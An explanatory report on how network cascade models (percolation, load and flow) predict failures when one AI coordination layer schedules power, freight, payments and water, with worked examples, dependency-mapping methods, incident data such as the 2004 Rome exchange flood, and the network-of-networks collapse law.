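# What cascade models predict when a shared AI coordination layer couples separate infrastructures

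## What a shared AI coordination layer is and what cascade models calculate

A shared AI coordination layer is an AI system, or a set of AI agents running on common models and data, that helps control two or more infrastructures, usually electricity, freight, payments, communications or water. Separate companies and public bodies own and run most of these infrastructures under their own rules, and they have little incentive to share data with one another (D'Souza, Brummitt and Leicht, 2014, *Modeling Interdependent Networks as Random Graphs*). A shared layer would coordinate systems that belong to these different owners. *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI* (2026), for example, describes agents that coordinate a city's transport, energy, housing and public services.

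The main worry about such a layer is cascades, which are chains of failures in which each failure causes or enables the next. Much of the hope is that a controller with a view of every network might stop a cascade that separate control rooms would miss. Physicists and engineers have modeled cascades inside single networks for decades, and since about 2010 they have also modeled cascades that cross from one network to another. A cascade model takes a map of the networks, an initial shock and a rule for how failure spreads, and calculates how much still works at the end. The choice of rule can determine whether a model predicts that connecting two networks makes them safer or more fragile.

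### One layer over three networks

Suppose a region has a power grid, a freight network and a payments network, each with its own control room. The three already depend on each other. Depots and bank data centers need electricity, some power stations burn fuel that arrives by rail, and haulers stop delivering if nobody can pay them. The region then has one AI system schedule all three. Every evening the system plans which generators will run, books the trains that carry their fuel and times the large payments, and it revises the plan through the day. If a transmission line starts to overload, the system can tell a refrigerated depot to cut its power draw for an hour and shift the deliveries to match. The grid's control room could not have done that alone, because it does not control deliveries.

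The layer can consist of many agents rather than one central program. In *Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Critical Infrastructures*, Ding and Pournaras (2026) argue for learning agents that each act on local observations and exchange information with a few neighbors, such as one agent at every junction of a road network. They favor this design partly because a central controller can be a single point of failure. Agents that all run the same model still form a shared layer, because one defect can affect them all.

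A model of the region represents each substation, depot and bank as a *node*. Two kinds of link join the nodes, and *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2020) gives their standard names. A *connectivity link*, such as a transmission line or rail route, runs inside one network and carries power, goods, money or data between its nodes. A *dependency link* runs between networks and makes a node in one stop working when a node in the other fails, as the depot does when its substation fails. The *coupling fraction* is the share of nodes in one network that are tied to nodes in another, from 0 when none are to 1 when all are.

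Many modelers then measure what survives by the *giant component*, the largest connected part of the network, and count every node outside it as failed. The *collapse threshold* is the share of nodes that must survive the first shock for a giant component to remain. Other modelers use *load served*, the share of demand still met after the cascade ends. The two measures can differ widely. If a grid splits into two equal halves, each with its own generators and customers, its giant component shrinks by half, but the grid may still serve nearly all its load.

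### A cascade traced by hand

A simple example, without the payments network or the AI, has six power stations, P1 to P6, and six freight depots, F1 to F6. Each station burns fuel from the depot with the same number, and each depot draws electricity from the station with the same number, so the coupling fraction is 1. Power lines join the stations in a row from P1 to P6. The freight routes are F5–F2, F2–F1, F1–F4, F4–F3 and F4–F6.

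A node fails if it has no path to the giant component of its own network or if its partner in the other network fails. A storm knocks out P2.

| Step | Network | What fails | Why | Still working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Power | P2, P1 | The storm takes P2, and P1's only line ran to P2 | P3, P4, P5, P6 |
| 2 | Freight | F1, F2, F5 | F1 and F2 lose their electricity; F5's only route ran to F2 | F3, F4, F6 |
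| 3 | Power | P5, P6 | P5 loses its fuel; P6's only line ran to P5 | P3, P4 |
| 4 | Freight | F6 | F6 loses its electricity | F3, F4 |

The cascade stops there because P3 and P4 still share a line and F3 and F4 still share a route. Because one station failed, each network has lost four of its six nodes. Without dependency links, the grid would have lost two stations in the same storm and the freight network would have lost none of its nodes.

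If P5 has a fuel stockpile and no longer needs F5, the cascade ends at step 2 with four stations and three depots working. This change lowers the power network's coupling fraction only from 1 to 5/6. In a network this small, the outcome depends on which station has the stockpile, and one at P3 would have changed nothing.

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) solves the same process for very large networks with randomly placed links. If nodes have four links on average, a single network keeps a giant component as long as more than 25 percent of its nodes survive the first shock. Two fully coupled networks need about 61 percent. Just below that threshold, their giant component disappears all at once, whereas a single network's shrinks gradually as fewer nodes survive.

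### Three families of model

The rules in the trace belong to *percolation* models, in which a node works if it is connected and its partner works. These models are appealing because they can be solved on paper and the order in which nodes fail doesn't change the result. They leave out everything that moves through the network, so they include no line capacities or customer demand. They also count any node outside the giant component as failed, which is often wrong for electricity. P1 in the trace might well keep its own town lit for as long as it had fuel, and grid operators sometimes split a grid into islands on purpose to stop a cascade. For that reason Valdez and colleagues, including Buldyrev, warn against applying the model directly to a power grid and its control system, which the original work used only as an illustration. D'Souza and colleagues also point out that the solved results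 describe the average over all random networks of a given type, while a regulator is concerned with one particular network.

*Load* models give each node a load and a capacity, and an overloaded node passes its load on. *Overload-Based Cascades in Multiplex Flow Networks with Partial Functionality* (2026) mainly uses the simplest version, in which all the surviving nodes share a failed node's load equally. Suppose six stations carry 10 units each and have a capacity of 12.5 each. If one fails, the other five carry 12 each and keep working. If two fail, the load on the other four rises to 15 each, and they all fail. In *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011), an overloaded node sheds one unit to each neighbor, including any in a second network, so the second network can absorb excess load but also send load back.

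Load models don't calculate the route that load takes. They send it to neighboring nodes, or to all the other nodes, by a rule that the modeler picks. The order of failures also matters in these models. Valdez and colleagues report that removing overloaded lines one at a time produces a different distribution of blackout sizes from removing them all at once. Models that let load cross between networks suit two neighboring power grids much better than a grid and a railway, since a railway cannot take on a grid's surplus electricity. *Analysis and Optimization of Robustness in Multiplex Flow Networks Against Cascading Failures* (2025) deals with this by keeping each kind of load inside its own network, while letting a node's survival depend on all the loads it carries.

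*Flow* models reroute power or goods by physical or economic rules. For electricity, they usually use a linear approximation of the circuit laws, Pᵢ = Σⱼ (θᵢ − θⱼ) / Xᵢⱼ. Here Pᵢ is the power that node i feeds into the grid (generation minus demand), θᵢ and θⱼ are the voltage angles at the two ends of a line, and Xᵢⱼ is the line's reactance, roughly its resistance to alternating current. After each failure, the model solves these equations again, removes lines that are now overloaded, and repeats. The next line to fail may be hundreds of miles away. For goods and money, Dong, Mostafizi and Wang describe input-output models in *Understanding Interdependencies between Systems towards Resilient Critical Lifeline Infrastructure*. These models track all purchases and sales between the sectors of an economy, so a shortfall in one sector's output becomes a shortage of inputs in others.

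Flow models simplify the fast behavior of spinning generators and the decisions of human operators under stress, and they need detailed data that owners rarely share. Each infrastructure also needs its own rules, so a flow model of the whole example region would have to combine three models.

In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) tested how much the extra realism of a flow model matters, using 40 control areas of the eastern North American grid. They removed up to ten nodes at a time and compared the blackout size from a flow model with a mostly topological measure (how many generators a node can no longer reach). Averaged over many runs, the two showed similar trends. But across individual runs the correlation was only 0.477, and for random failures it was 0.210. Many disturbances that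 cut off less than a tenth of the generator connections ended in very large blackouts.

*Comparing Topology-based and Flow-based Resilience Assessment of Interdependent Infrastructure Networks* (Yu, Wang and Baroud, 2021) reports a similar result for a coupled 49-node power and gas system. The topological version predicted higher resilience and faster repair under every type of attack, because it counted a node as working whenever a link reached it, whether or not enough power or gas arrived. The flow version left out the physical laws of both systems, so the comparison is a fairly mild test.

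The choice of model family can reverse the advice on coupling. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, coupled a model of the Polish grid to a communication network. No coupling was safest under percolation rules, but full coupling was safest in two of their three flow models.

### Four effects to weigh

The reversal occurs because coordination can stop cascades, a benefit that percolation models leave out. In the flow models of Korkali and colleagues, the communication network carries readings from overloaded lines to a control center, which cuts supply or demand at chosen nodes before more lines trip. An AI layer over several infrastructures could in principle do more. In the six-station trace, it could send fuel to P5 by truck from another depot as soon as F5 lost its route, ending the cascade at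 step 2.

However, the layer also creates *new dependency links*. Once stations and depots wait for the layer's schedule, its failure can stop all of them. The dependence can also be circular, because the layer itself needs electricity and communications. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives the example of AI systems that control the water supply used to cool the data centers AI runs on.

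*Common-mode failure* means that one defect or event disables several supposedly separate systems at once. If a faulty software update made the layer misread dates, the grid, the trains and the payments could all fail in the same minute without any failure spreading from one network to another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes this from a cascade and notes that correlated failures alone do not demonstrate one. The distinction matters in practice because a fuel stockpile at P5 does not protect against a bad update that reaches P5 directly.

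The remaining effect is *loss of the separation that once confined failures*. When three control rooms ran separate software, a fault in the payments software had no path to a switch in a substation, even if nobody had designed the separation as a safeguard. A shared layer may create that path. A false surge in payments data could look like a surge in demand, and the layer might start generators and redirect fuel trains in response. The grid did not depend on payments data before, so a dependency map drawn before the layer was introduced would miss this link. *Expert Assessment* (2025) warns of failures that cross "previously disconnected domains". *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from the Australian research agency CSIRO, describes software couplings that bypass physical isolation and do not appear in models of physical dependencies.

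### From communication networks to AI

Researchers built nearly all of these models for communication or control networks, or for infrastructures that supply each other directly, so applying them to an AI layer is an inference. Writers on AI risk mostly present it as one too. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) explicitly cites blackouts and flash crashes as non-AI examples of network effects, and *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* says only that similar dynamics could arise in AI and perhaps already do.

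The inference looks safe when the layer simply stops delivering its output. A depot that cannot move goods without a schedule will stop when the schedule stops, whether a radio network or an AI system was supposed to deliver it. The inference is much less secure for anything that depends on what the layer decides. An AI layer can produce a plausible but wrong plan. A communication network can lose or delay a message but does not fail in this way, and the standard models do not include this kind of failure.

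A search of preprints through late 2026 found no model that simulates one AI layer over several infrastructures, though one may exist, particularly in engineering journals or inside companies. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) has the closest formal structure. In its setup, many financial institutions run agents that all call one provider's model, and the minimum level of systemic risk rises as reliance on that provider becomes more concentrated. The paper covers a single sector, and its parameters are illustrative. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Zero-Dimensional Reduced-Order Model Planning* (2026) applies one AI workflow to both power and water networks, but as separate design problems, so a failure in one cannot spread to the other. Other experiments put AI agents in charge of one system at a time, such as a power grid in *Adaptive Line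 Switching for Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems* (2026) and a supply chain in *MANGO Arena* (2026).

The review by Thapa and colleagues gives a rough idea of how thin the wider literature is. Of the 226 sources it included on advanced AI and the security of critical infrastructure, 157 are relevant to the new capabilities that AI gives attackers and defenders. Only 23 are relevant to how failures spread between systems. Thapa and colleagues describe this evidence as sparse, partly because AI-driven cascades between sectors are hard to observe and validate.

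## Mapping what depends on the layer

The first job in judging a proposed layer is to draw a map of what depends on it. For each substation, depot, bank or pumping station, the assessor records what the site needs from the layer, how long it can run without that, what the layer needs from the site, and who can overrule the layer there. In the example region, part of the record might look like this (the times are invented):

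| Site | Needs from the layer | Can run without it for | The layer needs from it | Who can override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power station P5 | Output targets, fuel bookings | 3 days, on fuel at its depot | Electricity for the data center | Shift engineer |
| Refrigerated depot | Delivery slots, requests to cut power use | 12 hours, then trucks queue | Stock and temperature readings | Depot manager |
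| Bank data center | Timing of large payments | Until the evening settlement | Payment data | Treasury desk |
| Water pumping station | Pumping schedule | 24 hours, from its tank | Cooling water for the data center | Operator on site |
| Telephone exchange | Diesel deliveries during a blackout | 4 hours, on batteries | Links to every other site | Network control room |

The best way to fill in the third column is to cut the layer's feed and time what happens, since staff who haven't worked without it in a year may guess badly. The last column needs to include how the person reaches the switches as well as their job title, because someone who can reach them only through the layer's own network can't override anything once that network is down.

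A single number of hours also doesn't show how the damage builds up. *Time-based critical infrastructure dependency analysis for large-scale and cross-sectoral failures* (Stergiopoulos, Kotzanikolaou and colleagues, 2016) gives each link a likelihood, a worst impact *I* from 1 to 9, a time *T* when that impact is reached, and a growth pattern. It measures time in ten steps, from 15 minutes (step 1) to more than four weeks (step 10). At step *t*, the impact is I^(t/T) for slow growth, I × t/T for linear growth and I × log_T(t) for rapid growth. Suppose a depot without its schedule reaches its worst impact, 8, after 24 hours (step 5). After three hours (step 3), the impact is about 3.5 with slow growth, 4.8 with linear growth and 5.5 with rapid growth.

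The score for a chain of links is the product of the likelihoods along the chain and the impact at its end. When the likelihoods are unknown, each is set to 1. Most links to a new AI layer would have unknown likelihoods because the layer has no failure history, so the resulting scores would describe worst cases and could not serve as forecasts.

### Physical, cyber, geographic and logical links

Most maps sort dependencies by a scheme that Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly published in 2001. Kröger (2010), in *Emerging risks related to large-scale engineered systems*, sets out its four types:

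- *Physical*: one infrastructure needs another's output. Station P5 needs fuel from depot F5, and F5 needs electricity.
- *Cyber*: a site needs information. The depot needs the layer's delivery slots.
- *Geographic*: one local event can hit both sites. A substation and a telephone exchange may stand on the same flood plain.
- *Logical*: any other connection, including contracts, prices and human decisions. Haulers stop delivering when payments fail, although no pipe or cable joins a truck to a bank.

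The layer adds mostly cyber links. Some, such as the path from payments data to generator schedules, join sites that had no link before.

Geographic links differ from the rest because neither site needs the other. Klaver and Luiijf, in *Analyzing the Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructures*, would treat the flood as a common-cause (or common-mode) failure. They also put the use of the same vulnerable software in that class. On this view, the map should link two depots that run the same model, even if they are at opposite ends of the region.

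Kröger adds two properties from the same scheme. A link can be tight or loose, depending on how much slack it has. A heating system with no gas storage fails as soon as the gas does, while P5 has three days of slack. A link can also be indirect. The bank doesn't buy fuel from F5, but it uses electricity from a grid that P5 supplies.

Some links are easy to miss, even for the people who run the site. Klaver and Luiijf give the example of electricity networks that depend on precise timing signals. A grid company asked to list its suppliers may not mention a satellite clock. Other links appear only in an emergency. A hospital doesn't need diesel trucks every day, but in a long blackout it needs them, and a clear road, to keep its backup generator running. The map therefore needs separate entries for operation during a blackout.

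### What the layer needs in return

*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) points out that AI helps run power, transport and communications, and that its data centers need power, water and telecommunications. A map that shows only what the sites need from the layer would miss every route by which a failure can travel back to the layer. In the example region, the layer's data center has diesel generators for blackouts, and the layer books the trucks that deliver the diesel. This loop has no effect on an ordinary day, but in a long blackout the layer must keep running to book the fuel deliveries its generators need.

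Mobile network sites that serve remote areas often have only about two hours of battery backup, according to *What Happens When Europe's Data Stops Flowing*, a report by the consultancy BCG. A rural depot that connects to the coordination layer over a mobile network could therefore lose contact with it about two hours into a blackout, even if the layer's own data center has power for a week.

A flood in Rome shows how a loop of this kind can form without anyone planning it. Early on January 2, 2004, a cooling-water pipe burst in a major Telecom Italia exchange. The water stopped the diesel generators from starting, and the batteries eventually ran out. Fiumicino airport closed check-in and baggage services, and banks and post offices had delays.

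The city's power distributor, ACEA, had two control centers, one staffed and one unstaffed, with a main link and a backup link between them. The company expected the links to follow separate routes, but because of maintenance work both ran through the flooded exchange. From 9:32 to 10:55, ACEA's staff could not see or control any of the substations that reported through the unstaffed center.

The power stayed on because the weather was good and no substation needed an instruction. In worse weather, ACEA sent instructions at intervals about as long as the outage. If a storm had been bringing down lines that morning, the missing communication links would have slowed repairs. *Modelling interdependencies between the electricity and information infrastructures* (2008) calls this an *escalating* failure, in which a failure in one infrastructure worsens a separate failure in another.

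The exchange also drew electricity from an ACEA substation, which happened to report to the staffed center. Had it reported to the other center, ACEA would have lost control of the substation that fed the exchange. According to the case study that Kröger includes, operators must verify that backup links follow separate routes, even during maintenance. Because routes can change during such work, an entry on the map can go out of date within an afternoon.

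### Where recorded cascades began

Incident records give some idea of which routes matter most. Ouboter, Worm and colleagues cite European data on cascades in *Design of Robust Dependent Networks against Flow-based Cascading Failures*. In that data, 60 percent of cascades began in energy, and 22 percent of those reached telecommunications. Another 28 percent began in telecommunications, but only 2 percent of those reached energy. So out of 100 cascades, about 13 went from energy to telecommunications and fewer than one went the other way.

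They took these figures from a 2009 conference paper by Eric Luiijf and co-workers in the Netherlands, mostly at the research organization TNO. The team kept a daily record of serious infrastructure failures around the world, based on news reports. It held more than 2,375 incidents at the time, and the paper analyzed the European ones. The researchers sorted these into events that caused a failure in another infrastructure, events that resulted from one, and events that did neither. The percentages are shares of the cascades that reached the news, not the chance that a particular power failure will spread.

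The team's later papers reached similar conclusions. Using a record that had grown to more than 4,500 events, Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues (2010) found in *Empirical findings on European critical infrastructure dependencies* that fewer sectors drive cascades than many models suggest, and that reports hardly ever describe two infrastructures disrupting each other. In *The State and the Threat of Cascading Failure Across Critical Infrastructures*, van Eeten, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues (2011) found that cascades are not rare, but follow a few one-way paths out of energy and telecommunications and mostly stop quickly. Stergiopoulos and colleagues also note that failures rarely reach infrastructures four or five steps down a chain.

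This is evidence against the more dramatic models, including the model of back-and-forth collapse among the six stations and depots. Van Eeten and colleagues also argue that it weakens the case for more intrusive public oversight. That argument is somewhat persuasive for a region without a shared layer, but much less so for a region about to install one.

A record built from news reports can miss failures that don't interrupt service. It would probably list the Rome incident as a telecommunications failure that reached an airport, banks and post offices. ACEA's customers never lost power, so the 83 minutes without control of the substations might not be counted as an energy failure. Such a record is therefore little help in estimating how often operators lost control without interrupting service.

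The larger problem is that the 2 percent figure can't be assumed to apply to a grid that receives its schedule from outside. Ouboter and colleagues attribute the figure to the private communication links, separate from the public network, that most energy companies use to control their equipment. A shared layer could remove that protection, particularly if it runs in a commercial data center and reaches substations over public telecommunications.

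Better data may come, but slowly. In *Developing an impact database of climate-related damage to critical infrastructure*, Buch, Kreibich and Cominola (2026) write that free, consistent data on the effects of disruptions are still lacking. They are using language models to build a European database from newspaper articles and scientific papers. It covers floods, storms, droughts, heatwaves and wildfires, so it would not include a failed software update.

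Incident records can't supply the dependency map of a particular region. That has to come from the infrastructure owners, who may share more after a disaster. When Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico, the US Energy Department's Argonne National Laboratory collected dependency data from infrastructure owners and operators to support the recovery. *Modeling and solving cascading failures across interdependent infrastructure systems* (2024) uses an anonymized version of that data to search for the combination of assets whose loss would most harm service. Its model is a two-sided game in which one side, representing the disaster, disables assets and the other then limits the damage with what remains. Running the same search on a map that includes the coordination layer would show whether the worst combination contains the layer or its supplies.

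The Energy Department has since brought AI into this work. Officials say it helps them find weak points in the grid and model how critical systems depend on one another, according to Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026). Such tools could find links that people overlook, but the links they miss could be missing from every map they help make.

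### Advice and control in 2026

New York has begun to collect part of the record. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that on September 17, 2026, the state's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days and disclose the policies that govern it. The inquiry starts with the companies describing their own systems, although the headline calls it an audit. The commission's concerns include hallucinations, misconfiguration, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness".

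The order defines an AI system as one that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions". That definition is sensible for an inventory, but it covers both weather forecasts and automatic switches, which a dependency map has to separate. Operators can respond to a failed forecasting tool by returning to an older method and running the grid somewhat less efficiently, whereas the failure of a system that opens switches has an immediate effect.

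Most of the uses that Utility Dive describes in New York are advisory:

- Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, uses AI to spot possible equipment problems and improve inspections.
- The New York Power Authority uses it to analyze drone data on vegetation.
- National Grid has deployed a system called GridCARE to free up connection capacity for large customers, which affects planning more than minute-to-minute operation.

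Elsewhere, the South Carolina utility Santee Cooper is working with Google on forecasting.

Systems that act without a person's approval are more common in distributed energy, where there are too many batteries and thermostats for someone to approve each action. Utility Dive's editors say utilities already use learning algorithms for demand response (cutting or shifting customers' electricity use) and for pooling small energy resources. Tesla's Autobidder, for example, trades the output of grid batteries and dispatches them automatically. The US Energy Department wants more AI in the control room. Its Genesis Mission funds tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time, according to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026).

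Finance and logistics also have shared or large-scale systems, although less public material links them to infrastructure risk. BlackRock's Aladdin analyzes portfolio risk for many investment firms besides BlackRock, and people at those firms can disagree with its analysis. Amazon's DeepFleet, announced in 2025, acts directly by coordinating the movements of the company's warehouse robots.

Each of these named systems works within one sector. A search through early December 2026 found none that schedules infrastructures in different sectors for different owners, although one could exist without any public description. A partial version may be closer to existing, because Consolidated Edison and National Grid each run both gas and electricity networks and could use one model for both. New York's inventories could reveal such use, and might also show an electric utility and a water utility relying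 on the same supplier.

A system listed as advisory can in practice work like one that acts. An operator who has 20 seconds to accept a recommendation, and has accepted the last thousand, is not checking much. For each advisory system, the map should record how long operators have to decide, how often they refuse, and whether they can see the underlying readings without the tool. If they have only seconds, never refuse, and can't see the readings without the tool, the assessor should enter the system as one that acts.

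### What counts as surviving

After mapping the dependencies, the assessor must choose a measure of what survives a shock, and that choice can reverse the conclusion. In the earlier example of six stations and six depots, only P3 and P4 survive the storm that destroys P2 under the connectivity rules.

Now suppose each station can generate 10 units and each town uses 10, so total demand is 60. A station that loses its connection to the grid can still supply its own town. Depot F5 holds three days of fuel for P5, and depots get electricity first. The proposed layer would send fuel to P5 by truck when F5 loses its route. However, no station would run without the layer's schedule. The schedule would come from a data center near P4, over cables that follow the power lines. When P2 fails, P1 loses the schedule and shuts down.

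| Design | Stations in the giant component | Load served, first day | Load served after three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No layer | 2 of 6 | 50 of 60 | 40 of 60 |
| Layer, no local fallback | 4 of 6 | 40 of 60 | 40 of 60 |
| Layer, local fallback at P1 | 4 of 6 | 50 of 60 | 50 of 60 |

The layer doubles the number of surviving stations when survival is measured by the giant component. When the measure is load served, the layer leaves one more town dark on the first day, and the results with and without it are equal only once F5's fuel runs out. The choice of measure also affects the value of local fallback, the ability of a site to run safely on its own controls without the layer. Fallback at P1 keeps 10 more units of demand supplied, but the giant component stays at four because P1 is outside it either way. An assessor who looked only at the giant component would approve the layer and see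 no reason to pay for the fallback.

Load served is the better measure for electricity, but connectivity can suit other networks. Ouboter and colleagues use both. In their model, an isolated part of the grid still delivers whatever its own generators can produce. A communication node fails if its electricity supply drops below 75 percent of demand or if it loses contact with the giant component of its network. The stricter connectivity rule makes sense for telephones because an isolated exchange cannot reach anyone outside its area.

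Payments are like telephones in this respect, because a bank that cannot reach other banks cannot settle with them. For freight, the share of goods that arrive on time better reflects what customers lose. That share treats all cargo alike, so an assessor may want to count late insulin separately from late furniture.

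## Modeling the layer as a hub that every infrastructure depends on

Once the map shows which sites depend on the layer, a model can estimate how far a failure would spread. The simplest approach treats the layer as one more network, so the example region has four (power, freight, payments and the layer), and failures pass between them along dependency links. Buldyrev and colleagues solved this kind of model for two networks, and later work extended the solution to any number with a one-line equation. But the model's assumptions suit an AI layer poorly, and some of its best-known conclusions change when the layer is modeled as a handful of data centers.

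### Two networks, round by round

The two-network model follows the same rules as the example of the storm that hit the six stations and six depots. A cascade through 100,000 substations can't be traced by hand, so Buldyrev and colleagues treated each round as equivalent to one random shock to an undamaged network. A standard formula then gives the size of the giant component that remains. This works because the links inside each network are random and unrelated to those inside the other, so the depots that fail are a random selection with respect to the power network's links.

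Suppose both networks average five links per node, and a shock destroys 52 percent of the power nodes. The shortcut gives this sequence (some rounds omitted):

| Round | Network | Share of its nodes still working | Percentage points lost in that round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Power | 42.2% | 5.8 |
| 2 | Freight | 34.8% | 7.4 |
| 3 | Power | 31.3% | 3.5 |
| 5 | Power | 27.5% | 1.6 |
| 8 | Freight | 23.8% | 1.1 |
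| 11 | Power | 19.8% | 1.6 |
| 13 | Power | 14.6% | 3.1 |
| 14 | Freight | 9.1% | 5.5 |
| 15 | Power | 0% | 9.1 |

The cascade almost stops between rounds 6 and 10, when each round removes little more than one percent of the nodes. The losses then grow again, although an operator watching the totals might well have thought the worst was over. By round 15, the damage to the power network is equivalent to a random shock that spares only 18 percent of its nodes. A network with five links per node needs more than 20 percent of its nodes to hold together, so the power network falls apart and causes the freight network to collapse too.

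If the shock had destroyed 50 percent of the power nodes instead of 52, the cascade would have stopped with about 31 percent of each network working. A power network with no dependency links would have kept 42 percent of its nodes working after the 52 percent shock, because the cascade would have stopped at round 1.

Buldyrev and colleagues also simulated pairs of networks with 128,000 nodes each, just below the threshold. The runs followed the formula closely in the early rounds, but then some settled with a large working component while others disintegrated completely. Near the threshold, two regions with the same averages could therefore have opposite outcomes by chance. The model doesn't specify how long a round takes. It might take seconds if switches are tripping, or days if power stations are using up their fuel.

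### One law for any number of networks

Gao, Buldyrev and colleagues (2010), in *Robustness of a Network of Networks*, found the general law for random networks that depend on each other completely:

P = p[1 − exp(−kP)]ⁿ

- *n* is the number of networks.
- *k* is the average number of links that a node has inside its own network, assumed to be the same in every network.
- *p* is the share of nodes that survive the first shock in the network it hits.
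- *P* is the share of nodes in each network that still work when the cascade ends.

The part in brackets is the chance that a node has at least one working neighbor in its own network. A node has *k* neighbors on average and a share *P* of them still work, so it averages *kP* working neighbors. In a random network, the chance that it has none is exp(−*kP*). A site survives only if the shock spares it and it has a working neighbor in all *n* networks, so the bracket appears *n* times.

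The law also explains why coupled networks collapse suddenly. When *P* is small, the bracket is close to *kP*. For a single network, the right side is about *pkP*, which shrinks in proportion to *P*, so the giant component can shrink smoothly to zero as *pk* falls to 1. For two networks, the right side is about *p(kP)²*, which falls to a quarter if *P* halves. A small component can't sustain itself because every site in it needs a working neighbor in both networks, where working neighbors are scarce. With five links per node, the smallest component that two networks can sustain is 25 percent of the nodes. Below that, the only stable outcome is zero.

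To find the threshold, one can draw the right side of the law as a curve against *P* and look for where it crosses the diagonal line on which both sides are equal. Each crossing above zero is a possible working component. As *p* falls, the curve sinks, and at the threshold it only touches the line. Gao, Buldyrev and colleagues (2011), in *Robustness of a Tree-like Network of Interdependent Networks*, use this tangency condition. Where the curve touches the line, the two have the same height and the same slope:

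P = p(1 − e^(−kP))ⁿ

1 = npk · e^(−kP) · (1 − e^(−kP))ⁿ⁻¹

Dividing the first equation by the second removes *p* and leaves e^(kP) = 1 + nkP. For one network, the only solution is P = 0, which is the gradual decline. For four networks, the solution above zero is kP ≈ 2.337. With k = 5, *P* is about 0.467, and putting that back into the law gives p ≈ 0.702. The same steps give the other rows of this table:

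| Networks | Example | Collapse threshold | First loss that causes collapse | Still working just before collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Power | 0.20 | 80% | Close to 0% |
| 2 | Power, freight | 0.49 | 51% | 25% |
| 3 | Power, freight, payments | 0.62 | 38% | 38% |
| 4 | The same three and the layer | 0.70 | 30% | 47% |
| 5 | The same four and communications | 0.76 | 24% | 53% |

An isolated network survives the loss of almost 80 percent of its nodes. Three infrastructures and the layer they depend on all collapse when one of the four networks loses about 30 percent of its nodes. Just before the collapse, nearly half of each network is still working. The share still working is therefore a poor warning sign, and it becomes less reliable as the number of networks grows.

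The layer's contribution to this fragility depends on how tightly the infrastructures were coupled before. Adding the layer raises the threshold from 0.62 to 0.70 if the three infrastructures already depended on each other completely, and from 0.20 to 0.70 if they had no dependency links. Real regions lie in between, and supporters and critics of a proposal could each pick the comparison that suits them. The dependency map should determine which comparison is closer to a given region.

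The model's numbers are not forecasts, because some of its assumptions must be badly wrong for real infrastructure. By the same formula, four random networks need an average of at least 3.5 links per node, or the failure of a single node can destroy them all. The power grid of the western United States averages only 2.67 (Huang, 2014, *Interdependent Cyber Physical Systems*). That grid depends on communications, fuel deliveries and payments, and it loses single pieces of equipment all the time without such a collapse.

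### Why a star does no worse than a chain

In this model, a layer that every infrastructure depends on is no more dangerous than any other arrangement without loops. In their 2011 paper, Gao and colleagues simulated five networks of 100,000 nodes each, arranged in turn as a star, a chain and a branching tree. They destroyed 15 percent of the nodes in one network and averaged the results of 40 runs. The failures spread at different speeds, but all three arrangements ended with the same share of nodes working (about 76 percent, by the law above).

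Numbering the sites shows why the arrangement of the networks has no effect on which groups of sites survive. In a star, substation 17 and layer node 17 depend on each other, as do layer node 17 and depot 17, so if any of the three fails, the others fail too. In a chain, substation 17 might depend on depot 17, and depot 17 on bank 17, but the group still works or fails together. The arrangement changes only the order in which the group's members fail. The networks can therefore be treated as a single network of groups, with four or five types of link between them.

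So in this model the layer adds fragility because it is one more network, not because it is the hub. But Gao and colleagues found that a network with far more internal links than the rest causes almost no further damage. If each node in the layer had hundreds of links to other nodes in the layer, while the three infrastructures kept five per node, the threshold for all four networks would drop from 0.70 back to 0.62. A node in such a layer would hardly ever lose contact with the others, so it would fail only when its own site did.

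This result is reassuring for only one kind of coordination layer. The hub in the model is a network with as many nodes as the power grid, and each node serves a single site. That resembles a layer with a separate AI agent on its own computer at every substation and depot, and no common data center. The result has little bearing on a layer in which one control center runs every site.

The result also fails when dependencies form loops that don't return to the same site. Suppose substation 17 needs layer node 17, which needs telephone exchange 17, which draws its electricity from substation 42. If substation 42 fails, substation 17 fails too, and substation 42 depends on another substation in the same way. Gao and colleagues calculated in 2010 that, if such links are random, the number of initial failures needed to destroy almost everything grows only as the logarithm of the number of nodes.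 For networks of 100,000 nodes, about a dozen failures are enough.

*Percolation of a general network of networks* (Gao, Buldyrev and colleagues, 2013) shows that two networks are enough for this effect. If each node depends on one node in the other network but supports a different one, a single failure destroys both networks, however many internal links they have. Such loops are common in real infrastructure, and the telephone exchange in Rome is one example. They would be far less dangerous if the layer's computers could draw power from more than one substation.

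### Which assumptions produce the result

The sites numbered 17 in all the networks fail or survive together because of three assumptions: each site has exactly one partner in each network it depends on, the dependence runs both ways, and no site can function if a partner fails. Dropping any of these assumptions makes the arrangement matter again.

If dependence runs one way, the infrastructures depend on the layer but the layer does not depend on them. In a star, damage to the power grid then stays in the power grid, while damage to the layer reaches all three infrastructures. In a one-way chain from the layer to power, then freight, then payments, damage to the grid also reaches freight and payments. With one-way dependence, the star therefore contains most failures better than the chain, but it has one very important component. Partial dependence, in which some sites can run on their own,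 lowers the threshold and can make the collapse gradual.

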